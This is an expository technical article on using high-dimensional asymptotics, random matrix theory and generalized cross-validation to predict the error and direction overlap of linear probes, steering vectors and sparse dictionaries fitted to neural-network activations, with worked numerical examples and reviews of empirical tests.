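# Exact high-dimensional asymptotics for predicting how probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries behave

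## Probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries as high-dimensional estimates

An *activation* is the vector of p numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model, it is usually the vector for the last token (word or word fragment) of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, p is 4,096. Interpretability research tries to find out what networks represent internally, largely by fitting simple statistical objects to collections of activations. Probes read a concept from an activation, steering vectors change the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders break activations into many candidate concepts. Probes and steering vectors are often fitted to only hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples, so there can be fewer examples than coordinates.

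High-dimensional asymptotics is the branch of mathematical statistics that studies such estimates. For certain idealised data, it gives the exact limiting error of a fitted vector and the exact angle between that vector and the one the fit should have found. Empirical results are mixed on how well these formulas match real networks.

### Each method as a loss plus a penalty

A *probe* is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to read off a concept, for instance whether a sentence is grammatical. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b from an activation h and answers yes if the score is positive. With n labelled activations and labels y = ±1, the usual way to choose w and b is to minimise

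$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term, the logistic loss, grows when scores have the wrong sign. The second grows with the squared length of w, and the *ridge penalty* λ sets its weight. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this objective, up to the scaling of λ, to last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B and five other open models. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also use it in *RAPTOR* and choose λ by accuracy on held-out texts.

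A *steering vector* v is a direction that one adds to activations while the model runs, replacing h by h + αv, in order to change its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two common ways to get one. The first takes the weight vector of a trained probe. The second subtracts the mean activation on texts without the wanted behaviour from the mean on texts with it. No optimisation is visible in the subtraction, but it is the end point of a penalised family that Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study. Write Δμ for the difference of the two class means and Σ for the covariance of the activations within each class. Their directions are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which is the minimiser of

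$$\tfrac12\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w-w^{\top}\Delta\mu+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The first two terms favour a direction w along which the classes are far apart and each class varies little. The last term is the ridge penalty again. As λ grows, the effect of the covariance vanishes and w approaches the direction of the difference between the class means.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a one-hidden-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. Its output weights form a *dictionary* D, a set of m directions whose sparse combinations should reproduce the activations. The method is motivated by *superposition*, the idea that networks may store more concepts than they have activation dimensions by using overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Standard training minimises the average of ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where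 h is an activation, z holds the hidden units' activities, and the penalty on the sum of their absolute values pushes most of them to zero. With activations of dimension p = 4,096 and eight times as many directions, D has about 134 million entries to estimate. Even if D is known, finding z for a single activation involves 32,768 unknown coefficients and only 4,096 equations.

*Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) analyses the general problem of estimating a signal from linear measurements by minimising a convex loss plus λ times a convex penalty. Finding a sparse code z for a fixed dictionary D has this form. When D is learned together with z, the objective is no longer convex, so the theory for dictionary learning is weaker.

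### Why textbook statistics fails at 500 examples

In textbook theory, where the number of coefficients p is fixed and the sample size n grows, a logistic fit is nearly unbiased and standard formulas give the spread of its coefficients. A common rule of thumb is that these formulas are reliable once n is five or ten times p. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested them at n = 4,000 and p = 800, with simulated Gaussian inputs and no penalty. The fitted coefficients scattered around 1.499 times their true values. For coefficients whose true value was zero, the standard deviation was about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the textbook formula, and a significance test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 10.8%.

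The previous example had five examples per coordinate. With n = 500 labelled texts and p = 4,096 coordinates, the *sample ratio* δ = n/p is about 0.12, some forty times lower. If the coordinates of an activation are independent with variance 1, each coordinate of the average of the 500 vectors is off by only about 0.045. But the 4,096 squared errors add up to about 8.2, so the estimated mean is about 2.9 away from the true one. The covariance estimate is worse. Once the two class means are subtracted, the 500 vectors span at most 498 dimensions, and the sample covariance is exactly zero in the remaining 3,598. It therefore has no inverse, which is why Sadeghi and Becker need λ in their formula.

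A logistic probe without a penalty has a more basic problem, because no finite fit exists. Five hundred vectors in general position in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent, so for *any* assignment of labels, some w satisfies w·h = y on every training example. This w classifies the whole training set correctly, with a loss of 0.313 per example. Multiplying w by ten lowers the loss to 0.00005. The loss keeps approaching zero as the weights grow, and no finite w attains the minimum. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) gives the general rule that a finite fit exists only if no hyperplane separates the two classes. It also cites Thomas Cover's result that coin-flip labels are separable when δ = n/p is below 2. At p = 4,096 that means fewer than 8,192 texts, and labels with real signal are separable at still larger n. *The Asymptotic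 Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) points out that under Gaussian inputs the threshold depends on the ratio and the signal strength but not on the details of the covariance, so correlations between coordinates do not remove the problem.

Training sets in probing are often linearly separable. Gao and colleagues found a perfect linear separator in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer that they checked. Software still returns a vector in these cases, but its length depends on when the optimiser stopped, and its perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the network represents the concept. A penalty makes the fit finite, and it can allow recovery of the true coefficients where the unpenalised estimate does not exist. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) describes this recovery as a major advantage of regularization.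 At δ = 0.12, the estimate is therefore defined only once the penalty strength λ is specified.

Training on too few examples can also hide a concept that is present in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) studies whether a language model represents possible continuations in advance, using activations with 5,376 dimensions. The score on one control test rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852 (δ from 0.04 to 0.16). With only 218 examples, a researcher might have concluded that the information was missing.

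### The proportional limit

The remedy is to study the *proportional limit*, where n and p both grow while δ = n/p stays fixed, so the problem remains difficult instead of becoming easy as it does in the textbook limit. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) explains that low-dimensional intuition fails in this regime because long random vectors and large random matrices do not lie close to their means. However, single numbers computed from them often become nearly constant.

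An *exact* asymptotic result gives the number that a random error converges to as the sample size n and dimension p grow, whereas a bound only limits the error. For example, suppose we average n = 500 vectors of dimension p = 4,096. The error vector points in a new direction with every fresh sample, but its squared length stays close to 8.19, with a standard deviation of 0.18. With n = 5,000 and p = 40,960, the squared length is still 8.19 and the standard deviation falls to 0.06. A bound might state that the squared error is at most C·p/n for some constant C. If the best available C is 10, the bound permits 82 when the true value is 8.2. Thrampoulidis and colleagues complain that bounds with loose constants cannot show which of two estimators is better or which λ to use. However, exact results hold for the assumed data distribution, nearly always Gaussian, and are not guaranteed to hold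 for a real network's activations.

Measuring the error in a fitted direction requires knowing the correct one, so theorists work with data generated from a known direction. In a *teacher-student model*, the inputs are random, a fixed "teacher" direction β generates the labels, and the fitted model, the "student", estimates β from the examples. Gao and colleagues use the logistic version, in which the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·β)) for a Gaussian input x. In a *two-class Gaussian mixture*, one instead draws the label y = ±1 first and then the activation h = yμ + noise, so the classes are two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ.

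In either setting, the *overlap* is the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 when the directions are at right angles. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.1 is far above chance. For penalised probes, the limiting overlap comes from *fixed-point equations*, a few scalar equations that replace the fit over thousands of weights. Gao and colleagues have three equations in three unknowns.

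Such limits come from three tools. Random matrix theory replaces functions of a large random matrix, such as the inverse of a sample covariance plus λI, with fixed matrices that yield the same limiting scalars. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem replaces an optimisation problem involving a Gaussian data matrix with an easier one involving only two Gaussian vectors. The replica method, from the physics of disordered materials, averages over random data by treating several copies of the system at once and then letting the number of copies go to zero. This last step usually gives the right answer but is not rigorous.

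### Accuracy, direction and effect

A theory of probes and steering vectors could predict an estimate's accuracy on new data, the direction it finds, or the effect of using that direction inside the network. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting the others correctly.

In the two-class mixture with equally common classes and independent noise of variance 1, a probe with overlap q has test accuracy Φ(‖μ‖q), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If ‖μ‖ = 3, a probe with q = 0.5 has 93% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for a perfect direction. The probe is this accurate even though its direction is 60 degrees from μ. A unit-length steering vector made from it would have a component of 0.87 perpendicular to μ and only 0.5 along it.

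More data removes that error but not a second one, which arises when the noise is unequal across coordinates. The direction that best separates the classes is then Σ⁻¹Δμ, which differs from Δμ even with unlimited examples. For example, suppose two coordinates have within-class variances 9 and 1, and the mean difference is (3, 1). The best separating direction is proportional to (1/3, 1), and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.6. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which direction counts as the true one.

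The effect of steering also depends on the rest of the network. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for small α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the activation. Fitting a probe or subtracting two means does not involve J, so a formula for the overlap is not enough to predict the effect of steering.

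Measurements support this. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a starker difference between probing and steering in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts such as a list of weekdays to continue. A small nonlinear probe could recover the right next word from layer 5 in 91% of prompts, but steering with a mean difference did nothing at layer 13 and worked at layer 24.

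### Forecasts, trends and explanations

Predictions also differ in how easily a measurement could refute them. A *quantitative forecast* is a number computed without using the outcome that lands within a stated margin of it. A *correct trend* gets an ordering or shape right, for example that accuracy peaks at an intermediate λ, but the values are off or nobody computed them. An *after-the-fact explanation* accounts for a result that researchers already had, or matches it only after they used the result to tune the theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for the first kind, with falsifiable quantitative claims and explicit limits on where the theory applies.

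Candès and Sur meet that standard on simulated data. For classes split 90 to 10 and labels unrelated to the inputs, their formula predicts that the logistic fit stops existing at p/n = 0.255. In simulations with n = 4,000, the fit always existed when p/n was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28. This is a real forecast, but the data were Gaussian and satisfied the theory's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that 4,000 examples are enough for the limit to apply.

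The grade is usually lower on real activations. Gao and colleagues varied n at fixed p and compared measured probe accuracy with a predictor built on their formula. The median rank correlation over twelve settings was 0.86, but rank correlation would not detect a predictor that was ten points too high throughout. Each of the twelve figures is also the best over a grid of penalties, and the predictor takes some of its inputs from the fitted probe's own scores, so the trend is correct but relies partly on hindsight. Gao and colleagues call the role of their theory "explanatory rather than prescriptive".

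## Random matrix theory for ridge regression probes

A ridge regression probe predicts a number y from an activation, for example the year in which a named person was born. Its weights minimise the squared error plus a ridge penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w\cdot h_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

It also works for yes/no concepts if one codes the labels as y = ±1. Unlike the logistic probe, it has an explicit solution. Write X for the n × p matrix whose rows are the activations, after subtracting their mean, and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance. Then

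$$\hat w=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac{X^{\top}y}{n}.$$

For two classes, Xᵀy/n is a multiple of the difference between the class means, and ŵ points in the same direction as the penalised family that Sadeghi and Becker studied. The difficulty is that Σ̂ is a poor estimate of the true covariance Σ when n is comparable to p. Random matrix theory describes exactly how Σ̂ differs from Σ, which is enough to predict the probe's error.

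### Why the sample eigenvalues spread

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the activations along its principal directions. Suppose that the p coordinates are independent with variance 1, so that every eigenvalue of Σ equals 1. In the textbook limit, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ all approach 1 too. In the proportional limit they stay spread out. Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that their histogram converges to a fixed shape, with density

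$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi (p/n)\,x},\qquad a,b=\left(1\mp\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2,$$

between a and b, plus a spike at zero if p > n. With n = 4,000 and p = 800, the sample eigenvalues run from 0.31 to 2.09. With n = 500 and p = 4,096, there are 500 nonzero eigenvalues between about 3.5 and 14.9, and the other 3,596 are zero. Every true value is still 1.

The spread of the sample eigenvalues is a selection effect. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum sample variance over all directions, and with thousands of dimensions, some direction always has a sample variance above its true variance by chance. The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum over the same directions, so it is too small.

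### The resolvent and the effective penalty

Suppose for now that the labels are noiseless, y = β·h for some true direction β. Substituting into the solution gives

$$\beta-\hat w=\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta .$$

So one random matrix, Q = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, determines the whole error. Mathematicians call it the *resolvent* of Σ̂, evaluated at −λ. As Liao and Mahoney explain, it carries information about both eigenvalues and eigenvectors, whereas its trace keeps only the eigenvalues. As n and p grow, numbers such as aᵀQb, for fixed vectors a and b, settle down although Q itself does not. In that sense one can make the replacement

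$$\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\;\approx\;\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}.$$

The right side contains the true covariance and no randomness. The price is that a larger *effective penalty* κ takes the place of λ.

One can find κ by leaving out a single example. Let Q₋ᵢ be the resolvent with example i removed from the sum in Σ̂. A standard formula for matrix inverses (Sherman-Morrison) gives

$$Q\,h_i=\frac{Q_{-i}\,h_i}{1+h_i^{\top}Q_{-i}h_i/n}.$$

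Since hᵢ is independent of Q₋ᵢ, the term hᵢᵀQ₋ᵢhᵢ/n averages over thousands of coordinates and comes out nearly the same for every example. Call this number t. It is close to tr(ΣQ)/n. Multiplying by hᵢᵀ and averaging over the examples gives QΣ̂ ≈ QΣ/(1 + t). But QΣ̂ + λQ = I by the definition of Q, so Q ≈ (Σ/(1 + t) + λI)⁻¹. This is the replacement above, with κ = λ(1 + t). Putting this Q back into the definition of t gives an equation for κ alone:

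$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda}{1-d_1/n},\qquad d_1=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{s_i}{\kappa+s_i},$$

where s₁, …, s_p are the eigenvalues of Σ. The sum d₁ is an *effective dimension*. A direction counts for almost 1 if its variance is far above κ and for almost nothing if it is far below. As κ appears on both sides, one solves the equation numerically, and there is exactly one positive solution. It is never smaller than λ. When p > n, κ stays positive even as λ goes to zero, so a probe with no penalty behaves as if it had one.

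### The test error in terms of eigenvalues and alignment

The same leave-one-out step relates training error to test error. If the probe predicts example i after training on all the others, its error on that example is 1 + t times the error it makes when example i is in the training set. A left-out example is as good as a new one, so

$$\text{test error}\approx(1+t)^2\times\text{training error}=\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\right)^2\times\text{training error}.$$

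With noiseless labels the training error is λ²βᵀQΣ̂Qβ, and QΣ̂Q is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ. Replacing λQ by κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, differentiating and multiplying by (κ/λ)² gives the risk formula. Label noise of variance σ² adds one term:

$$R=\frac{1}{1-d_2/n}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+s_i}\right)^2 s_i(\beta\cdot v_i)^2+\sigma^2\right],\qquad d_2=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{s_i^2}{(\kappa+s_i)^2}.$$

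Here vᵢ is the eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue sᵢ, and R is the mean squared error on new, equally noisy labels. The product sᵢ(β·vᵢ)² is the part of the target's variance along direction i. The factor in front of it is the fraction the probe fails to learn, which is close to 0 when sᵢ is far above κ and close to 1 when sᵢ is far below κ. The factor 1/(1 − d₂/n) accounts for the probe fitting some of the variation it leaves unexplained as if it were signal.

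The simplest case has p = 2n, all sᵢ = 1, no noise and λ → 0. The equation for κ becomes 1 = 2/(κ + 1), so κ = 1. Then d₂/n = 2/4, the factor in front is 2 and the unlearned fraction is 1/4, so the risk is ‖β‖²/2, half of the signal energy. The same result follows from geometry. Without noise, the unpenalised probe is the projection of β onto the span of the n training activations, and projecting onto the span of n random vectors in 2n dimensions keeps half of β's squared length on average. The probe's overlap with β is therefore √0.5 ≈ 0.71. With n = 500 and p = 4,096, κ is 7.19, the probe misses 88% of the signal energy and the overlap is 0.35.

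The penalty is useful when the labels are noisy. With p = 2n as before and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1, the unpenalised probe has R = 2.5, which is worse than the 2.0 from always predicting the average label. Setting λ = 2, the best value in this case, raises κ to 3.56 and lowers R to 1.78.

Real activations have unequal variances, so a probe's error depends as much on where the target lies as on the spectrum. Take n = 500 and p = 4,096 again, with 100 directions of variance 20 and 3,996 of variance 0.1, no noise and λ → 0. The solution is κ ≈ 0.89. If the target lies entirely in the 100 strong directions, the probe misses 0.25% of the target's variance. If it lies entirely in the weak directions, the formula gives an error of 110% of that variance, which is worse than predicting the average. The two cases differ only in *alignment*, which is how much of the target lies along high-variance directions.

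### Estimating the error from training data alone

The risk formula requires knowing Σ and β, but a researcher who knew β would not need a probe. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, therefore call it the "omniscient" risk estimate. Substituting the sample eigenvalues for the true ones does not solve this. In the case with 500 examples and 4,096 equal variances, it gives κ = 0 and a predicted error of zero as λ → 0, instead of κ = 7.19 and an error of 88%.

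There is a better route, because the relation between training and test error involves only κ/λ, and this ratio can be computed from the data. Taking the trace in the replacement formula shows that d₁ is close to

$$\hat d_1=\sum_i\frac{\hat s_i}{\lambda+\hat s_i},$$

where the ŝᵢ are the sample eigenvalues and λ has taken the place of κ. The resulting estimate of the test error is *generalized cross-validation* (GCV):

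$$\mathrm{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-\hat d_1/n)^2}.$$

Craven and Wahba introduced generalized cross-validation (GCV) in 1978. They and Golub derived it heuristically, by modifying ordinary cross-validation so that rotating the data does not change the result. In the random matrix argument, GCV works because the sample eigenvalues differ from the true ones in a predictable way. As λ → 0 with p > n, the estimate of κ becomes the harmonic mean of the nonzero sample eigenvalues. In the case with 500 examples, those eigenvalues lie between 3.5 and 14.9, and their harmonic mean is 7.19, which is the correct κ.

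| Quantity | Requires the true Σ or β | Computable from the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Effective penalty κ | Solve κ = λ/(1 − d₁/n) with the true eigenvalues | λ/(1 − d̂₁/n) |
| Test error | Risk formula | GCV |
| Forecast for a larger n | Risk formula at the new n | Only by extrapolating a fitted trend |
| Overlap with β | Yes | No, GCV estimates the error only |

The last row matters for steering. Each direction contributes to the test error in proportion to its variance, so a probe can put large, wrong weights on directions of almost no variance without predicting much worse. These weights do change the angle between ŵ and β. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) calculates that if the target has standard deviation σ_y, an unpenalised probe typically gives an unrelated direction with standard deviation σᵥ a weight of about σ_y/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ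 shrinks.

Wei and colleagues prove that GCV approaches the true risk whenever the local Marchenko-Pastur law, a precise version of the replacement formula, holds for the data. The law has been proved for features that are linear combinations of independent variables, which includes Gaussian data, but it remains a hypothesis for other data. Their bound on the error of GCV shrinks roughly like 1/√n but also contains a factor 1/λ. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which they consider natural, the bound grows with n and no longer guarantees that GCV is accurate, so the support for using GCV with weak penalties is empirical.

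### The founding test, on image networks

Wei and colleagues asked whether any of this holds for features from real networks. They used residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, with 18 to 101 layers, on five image datasets. Some networks had random weights, and others had learned to classify ImageNet, a large image collection. The features for each image were the derivatives of a network output with respect to every parameter, rather than activations. This gives one coordinate per parameter, or 44 million for the largest network. Regression on these *tangent-kernel features* approximates fine-tuning the network. The targets were the class labels, coded as one indicator per class, and the risk was the squared error summed over classes, scaled so that predicting the average gives at most 1.

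The experiments varied n and λ for each network and dataset, computed GCV from the training set and compared it with the measured test risk. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured risk in both absolute and relative terms, so for a true risk of 0.30 the prediction was usually between about 0.27 and 0.33. The agreement was nearly perfect for large nλ and slightly worse for small nλ, where the theory is also weakest. It also held at the best λ, where the test error was far above the training error. Several earlier proofs cover only cases where κ/λ is at most 2, which means the test error is at most four times the training error.

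Wei and colleagues compared GCV with two other predictors. The norm-based predictor is ‖ŵ‖/√n, which appears in many classical bounds. The spectrum-only predictor uses the eigenvalues but assumes that the target has no preferred direction. Its two free constants were fitted to the measured risks, an advantage that GCV did not have. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the measured risk, and the rate α at which the risk falls with sample size (as n^−α, at the best λ).

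| Dataset and network | GCV | Spectrum-only | Norm-based | Measured α | α from GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – |
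| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

The norm-based predictor gets the direction of change in test error wrong everywhere. As n grows, the norm of the fitted weights increases, even after dividing by √n, while the test error falls. The true β seems to have so much of its length in low-variance directions that its norm is effectively infinite. The risk formula still applies because it depends on the target's variance, which is finite, and not on ‖β‖.

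The 0.09 figure measures the size of the errors, so this counts as a quantitative forecast, but only of the test error from a training set of the same size. GCV does not predict how a probe would do with ten times the data until somebody has collected at least part of that data.

Wei and colleagues also indirectly tested the random matrix law itself. If the law holds, a quantity computed from the training data should depend on n and λ only through κ. They plotted this quantity against the estimated κ for several sample sizes, and the curves almost coincided.

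The main limitation for interpretability is the choice of features. The main experiment uses tangent-kernel features, which are millions of derivatives, whereas a probe uses the hundreds or thousands of activations in one layer. An appendix repeats the experiment on the last-layer activations of pretrained networks, with sample sizes both above and below the dimension, and Wei and colleagues report that GCV "continues to perform well". They show this only in plots, without error rates or correlations, so the evidence is weaker for actual probes than for tangent-kernel features. Regression on the last layer was also less accurate on CIFAR-100, where it misclassified 33.9% of test images, compared with 19.0% for the tangent-kernel features.

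### Why pretrained features did better

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained features decayed more slowly than those of features from a randomly initialised network, so the pretrained features had a higher effective dimension. This contradicts a common explanation for the success of pretraining, which is that it produces simple, low-dimensional features. Based on the spectrum alone, the pretrained features should have performed worse than the random ones.

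Alignment explains the difference. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like i^−(1+a) and the squared coefficients (β·vᵢ)² fall like i^−b, so that a larger b means a target more concentrated in the leading directions. For noiseless labels and the best λ, the risk formula gives an error that falls like n^−(a+b). Estimating a and b directly from the sample covariance would be unreliable because its eigenvalues converge slowly. Wei and colleagues instead estimated them from quantities that the random matrix law relates to κ.

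For CIFAR-100, pretraining lowered a from 0.482 to 0.257 but raised b from −0.466 to −0.128. The predicted rate a + b rose from 0.016 to about 0.128, and the measured rate from 0.014 to 0.124. Ten times more data therefore reduces the error by 3% with the random network and by 25% with the pretrained one. On CIFAR-10 the measured rate rose from 0.059 to 0.162. On Fashion-MNIST it rose only from 0.166 to 0.188, because large changes in the spectrum and the alignment nearly cancelled each other.

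A layer's spectrum alone is not enough to predict how well a probe will learn a concept. Two concepts probed at the same layer share Σ, and therefore κ at a given n and λ, but one may be easy to learn and the other nearly impossible.

### A formula for any fixed representation

The derivation above assumed that the target is a linear function of the activation plus independent noise. A concept such as a birth year is at best partly linear in the activation. Wei and colleagues' framework can include the nonlinear remainder, but their guarantee for a general remainder does not improve as n grows.

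Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, prove a risk formula that covers this case. A fixed map F, which can be the intermediate layers of a pretrained network, turns an input u into features z = F(u). A ridge regression predicts y from z, but the true target is linear in u rather than in z. The formula depends on the covariances of u and z and the cross-covariance between them, and its effective penalty is again κ = λ(1 + t). It can be rearranged into the same form as the risk formula above, with β replaced by the coefficients of the best linear readout from z. The part of the target that no linear readout from z can capture is added to σ² as extra noise, so a partly nonlinear concept behaves like a linear one with noisier labels.

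The theorem requires *concentrated* features, meaning that any smooth one-number summary of z stays within a bounded distance of its mean however large p becomes. It does not establish whether language-model activations meet this condition. The formula is also omniscient, meaning that it depends on population quantities that are unknown in practice. Moakher and colleagues tested it on echo-state networks, recurrent networks with fixed random weights, and not on language models.

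*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to making the omniscient formula usable. For kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a large set of nonlinear features, the paper approximates the feature eigenvalues and eigenvectors from the covariance of the raw images. It combines these with a polynomial decomposition of the target, and the resulting curves of test error against sample size were accurate on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. The approach partly suits probes, because unlabelled activations are easy to collect and one can estimate Σ from far more examples than have labels, but the alignment still has to be estimated from labelled data.

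*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that these formulas are usually accurate even at modest n, but can underestimate the error near the *interpolation peak*, the sample size at which an unpenalised fit can just match every training label. The measured error exceeded the prediction there for regression on short sequences of one-dimensional data, most visibly at a small ridge penalty, but not for Gaussian data with the same means and covariances.

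### Tests on language-model activations

There is less evidence from language models, but one recent experiment allows a numerical check of GCV. Emneby and colleagues fitted regression probes for birth year to layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, where p = 4,096, with the target scaled to variance 1. With 6,400 training prompts and 1,600 test prompts, the unpenalised probe had a training error of 0.05 and a test error of 0.38. Emneby and colleagues do not use GCV, but it can be calculated from their figures. Without a penalty and with n > p, the effective dimension d̂₁ equals p, so GCV estimates the test error as 0.05/(1 − 4,096/6,400)², or 0.39.

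Because the training error is rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.42. A more precise estimate comes from the probe trained on all 8,000 prompts, which had a training error of 0.0671. In this setting, theory gives a training error of σ²(1 − p/n) and a test error of σ²/(1 − p/n), so σ² must be 0.1375. With no free constants left to adjust, the formulas then predict a training error of 0.050 and a test error of 0.382 for 6,400 prompts. The measured errors were 0.05 and 0.38. This check covers only one concept in one layer of one model. It is also an easy case for the theory, because with n > p and no penalty, the eigenvalues and the alignment drop out of the formula. It therefore supports the link between training and test error but not the rest of the risk formula.

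With a strong ridge penalty, the same split gave 0.27 in training and 0.28 on the test prompts. If GCV is right, a gap this small implies an effective dimension of roughly a hundred out of 4,096, or at most a few hundred allowing for rounding. This is plausible given the spectrum. The top principal component had a variance of 25,570, while the variance along the ridge probe's direction was 3.83. Emneby and colleagues also measured the covariance between birth year and each principal component, and 3,976 of the 4,096 values were within three standard errors of zero.

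Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, tested a related theory on a wider set of tasks. Their probe projects the activations onto the top m principal components, computed from unlabelled data, and then fits a regression without a penalty. This limits the effective dimension sharply at m, whereas ridge limits it gradually. Their exact formula for data with one dominant direction contains a variance term that diverges at m = n. It predicts that keeping few components is best with plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, and that keeping nearly all of them is best with many labels.

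They compared this with linear probes on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using nine text classification datasets. On a sentiment task with 2,000 labelled examples, probes on longer-trained checkpoints did best with stronger compression, while with more labels accuracy rose with m. Flipping some training labels lowered the best m, which the theory also predicts. With only about 100 labels, however, the best m was high again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the leading directions, a reasonable explanation but one that came after the result. Pythia's eigenvalues follow an approximate power law, unlike the spectrum in the theory, and the match is in the direction of the effects, not their numerical values.

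### When the examples are not independent

GCV assumes that a left-out example is as good as a new one. This fails when the training set contains near-copies of that example, which is normal when training a probe on many tokens of the same text. In the extreme case where each of the 6,400 birth-year prompts appeared twice in the training set, the unpenalised probe and its training error would be unchanged. But the GCV formula would use 12,800 examples and estimate the test error at 0.05/(1 − 0.32)², or 0.11, when the true value is 0.38.

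Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, analyze the general case. In their simulations, the correlation between examples decays exponentially with their distance in the sequence. When it decays almost immediately, GCV and its variants agree with the measured test error. When it extends over about 100 examples, the earlier versions fail, some overestimating the error and others underestimating it. Their corrected estimator, CorrGCV, stays accurate, but it requires that the correlations between examples be known and that the label noise have the same correlations as the data. They also show that test examples correlated with the training set make a model look better than it is, so holding out random tokens from the training texts does not solve the problem. Training a probe on one activation per text and holding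 out whole texts avoids most of this problem.

Averaging several probes causes a similar failure. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) reports that GCV does not converge to the true error when applied to the average of any finite number of ridge predictors that share some training examples, because the overlap makes the individual fits correlated.

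## Exact overlaps for directions taken from class means and principal components

Generalized cross-validation estimates a probe's error, but not the angle between its weights and the true direction. That angle has a short exact formula for two simple directions, the difference between class means and the top principal component. Only the difference of means requires labels, so comparing the formulas also shows how much labels help in estimating the true direction.

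### The difference of class means

Take the two-class Gaussian mixture, h = yμ + noise, with equally many examples in each class and noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Half the difference between the two class means is

$$\hat m=\mu+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is an average over the noise of all n examples and has variance 1/n in each of its p coordinates. The product μ·ε has a standard deviation of only ‖μ‖/√n, so ε is almost perpendicular to μ. But ε is long, with a squared length close to p/n. Therefore m̂·μ ≈ ‖μ‖² and ‖m̂‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + p/n, which gives

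$$\cos^2(\hat m,\mu)=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+p/n}.$$

With p = 4,096, n = 400 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the signal contributes 4 to the squared length of the estimate and the noise contributes 10.24. The overlap is √(4/14.24) ≈ 0.53, so the estimated direction is 58 degrees from the true one. Its accuracy on new examples is Φ(2 × 0.53), or 86%, compared with 98% for the true direction.

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derive the same accuracy. They also prove that no method, including a more elaborate probe, can beat it in this model if the true direction is equally likely to be any direction. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) shows that class averages are also optimal for more than two balanced classes.

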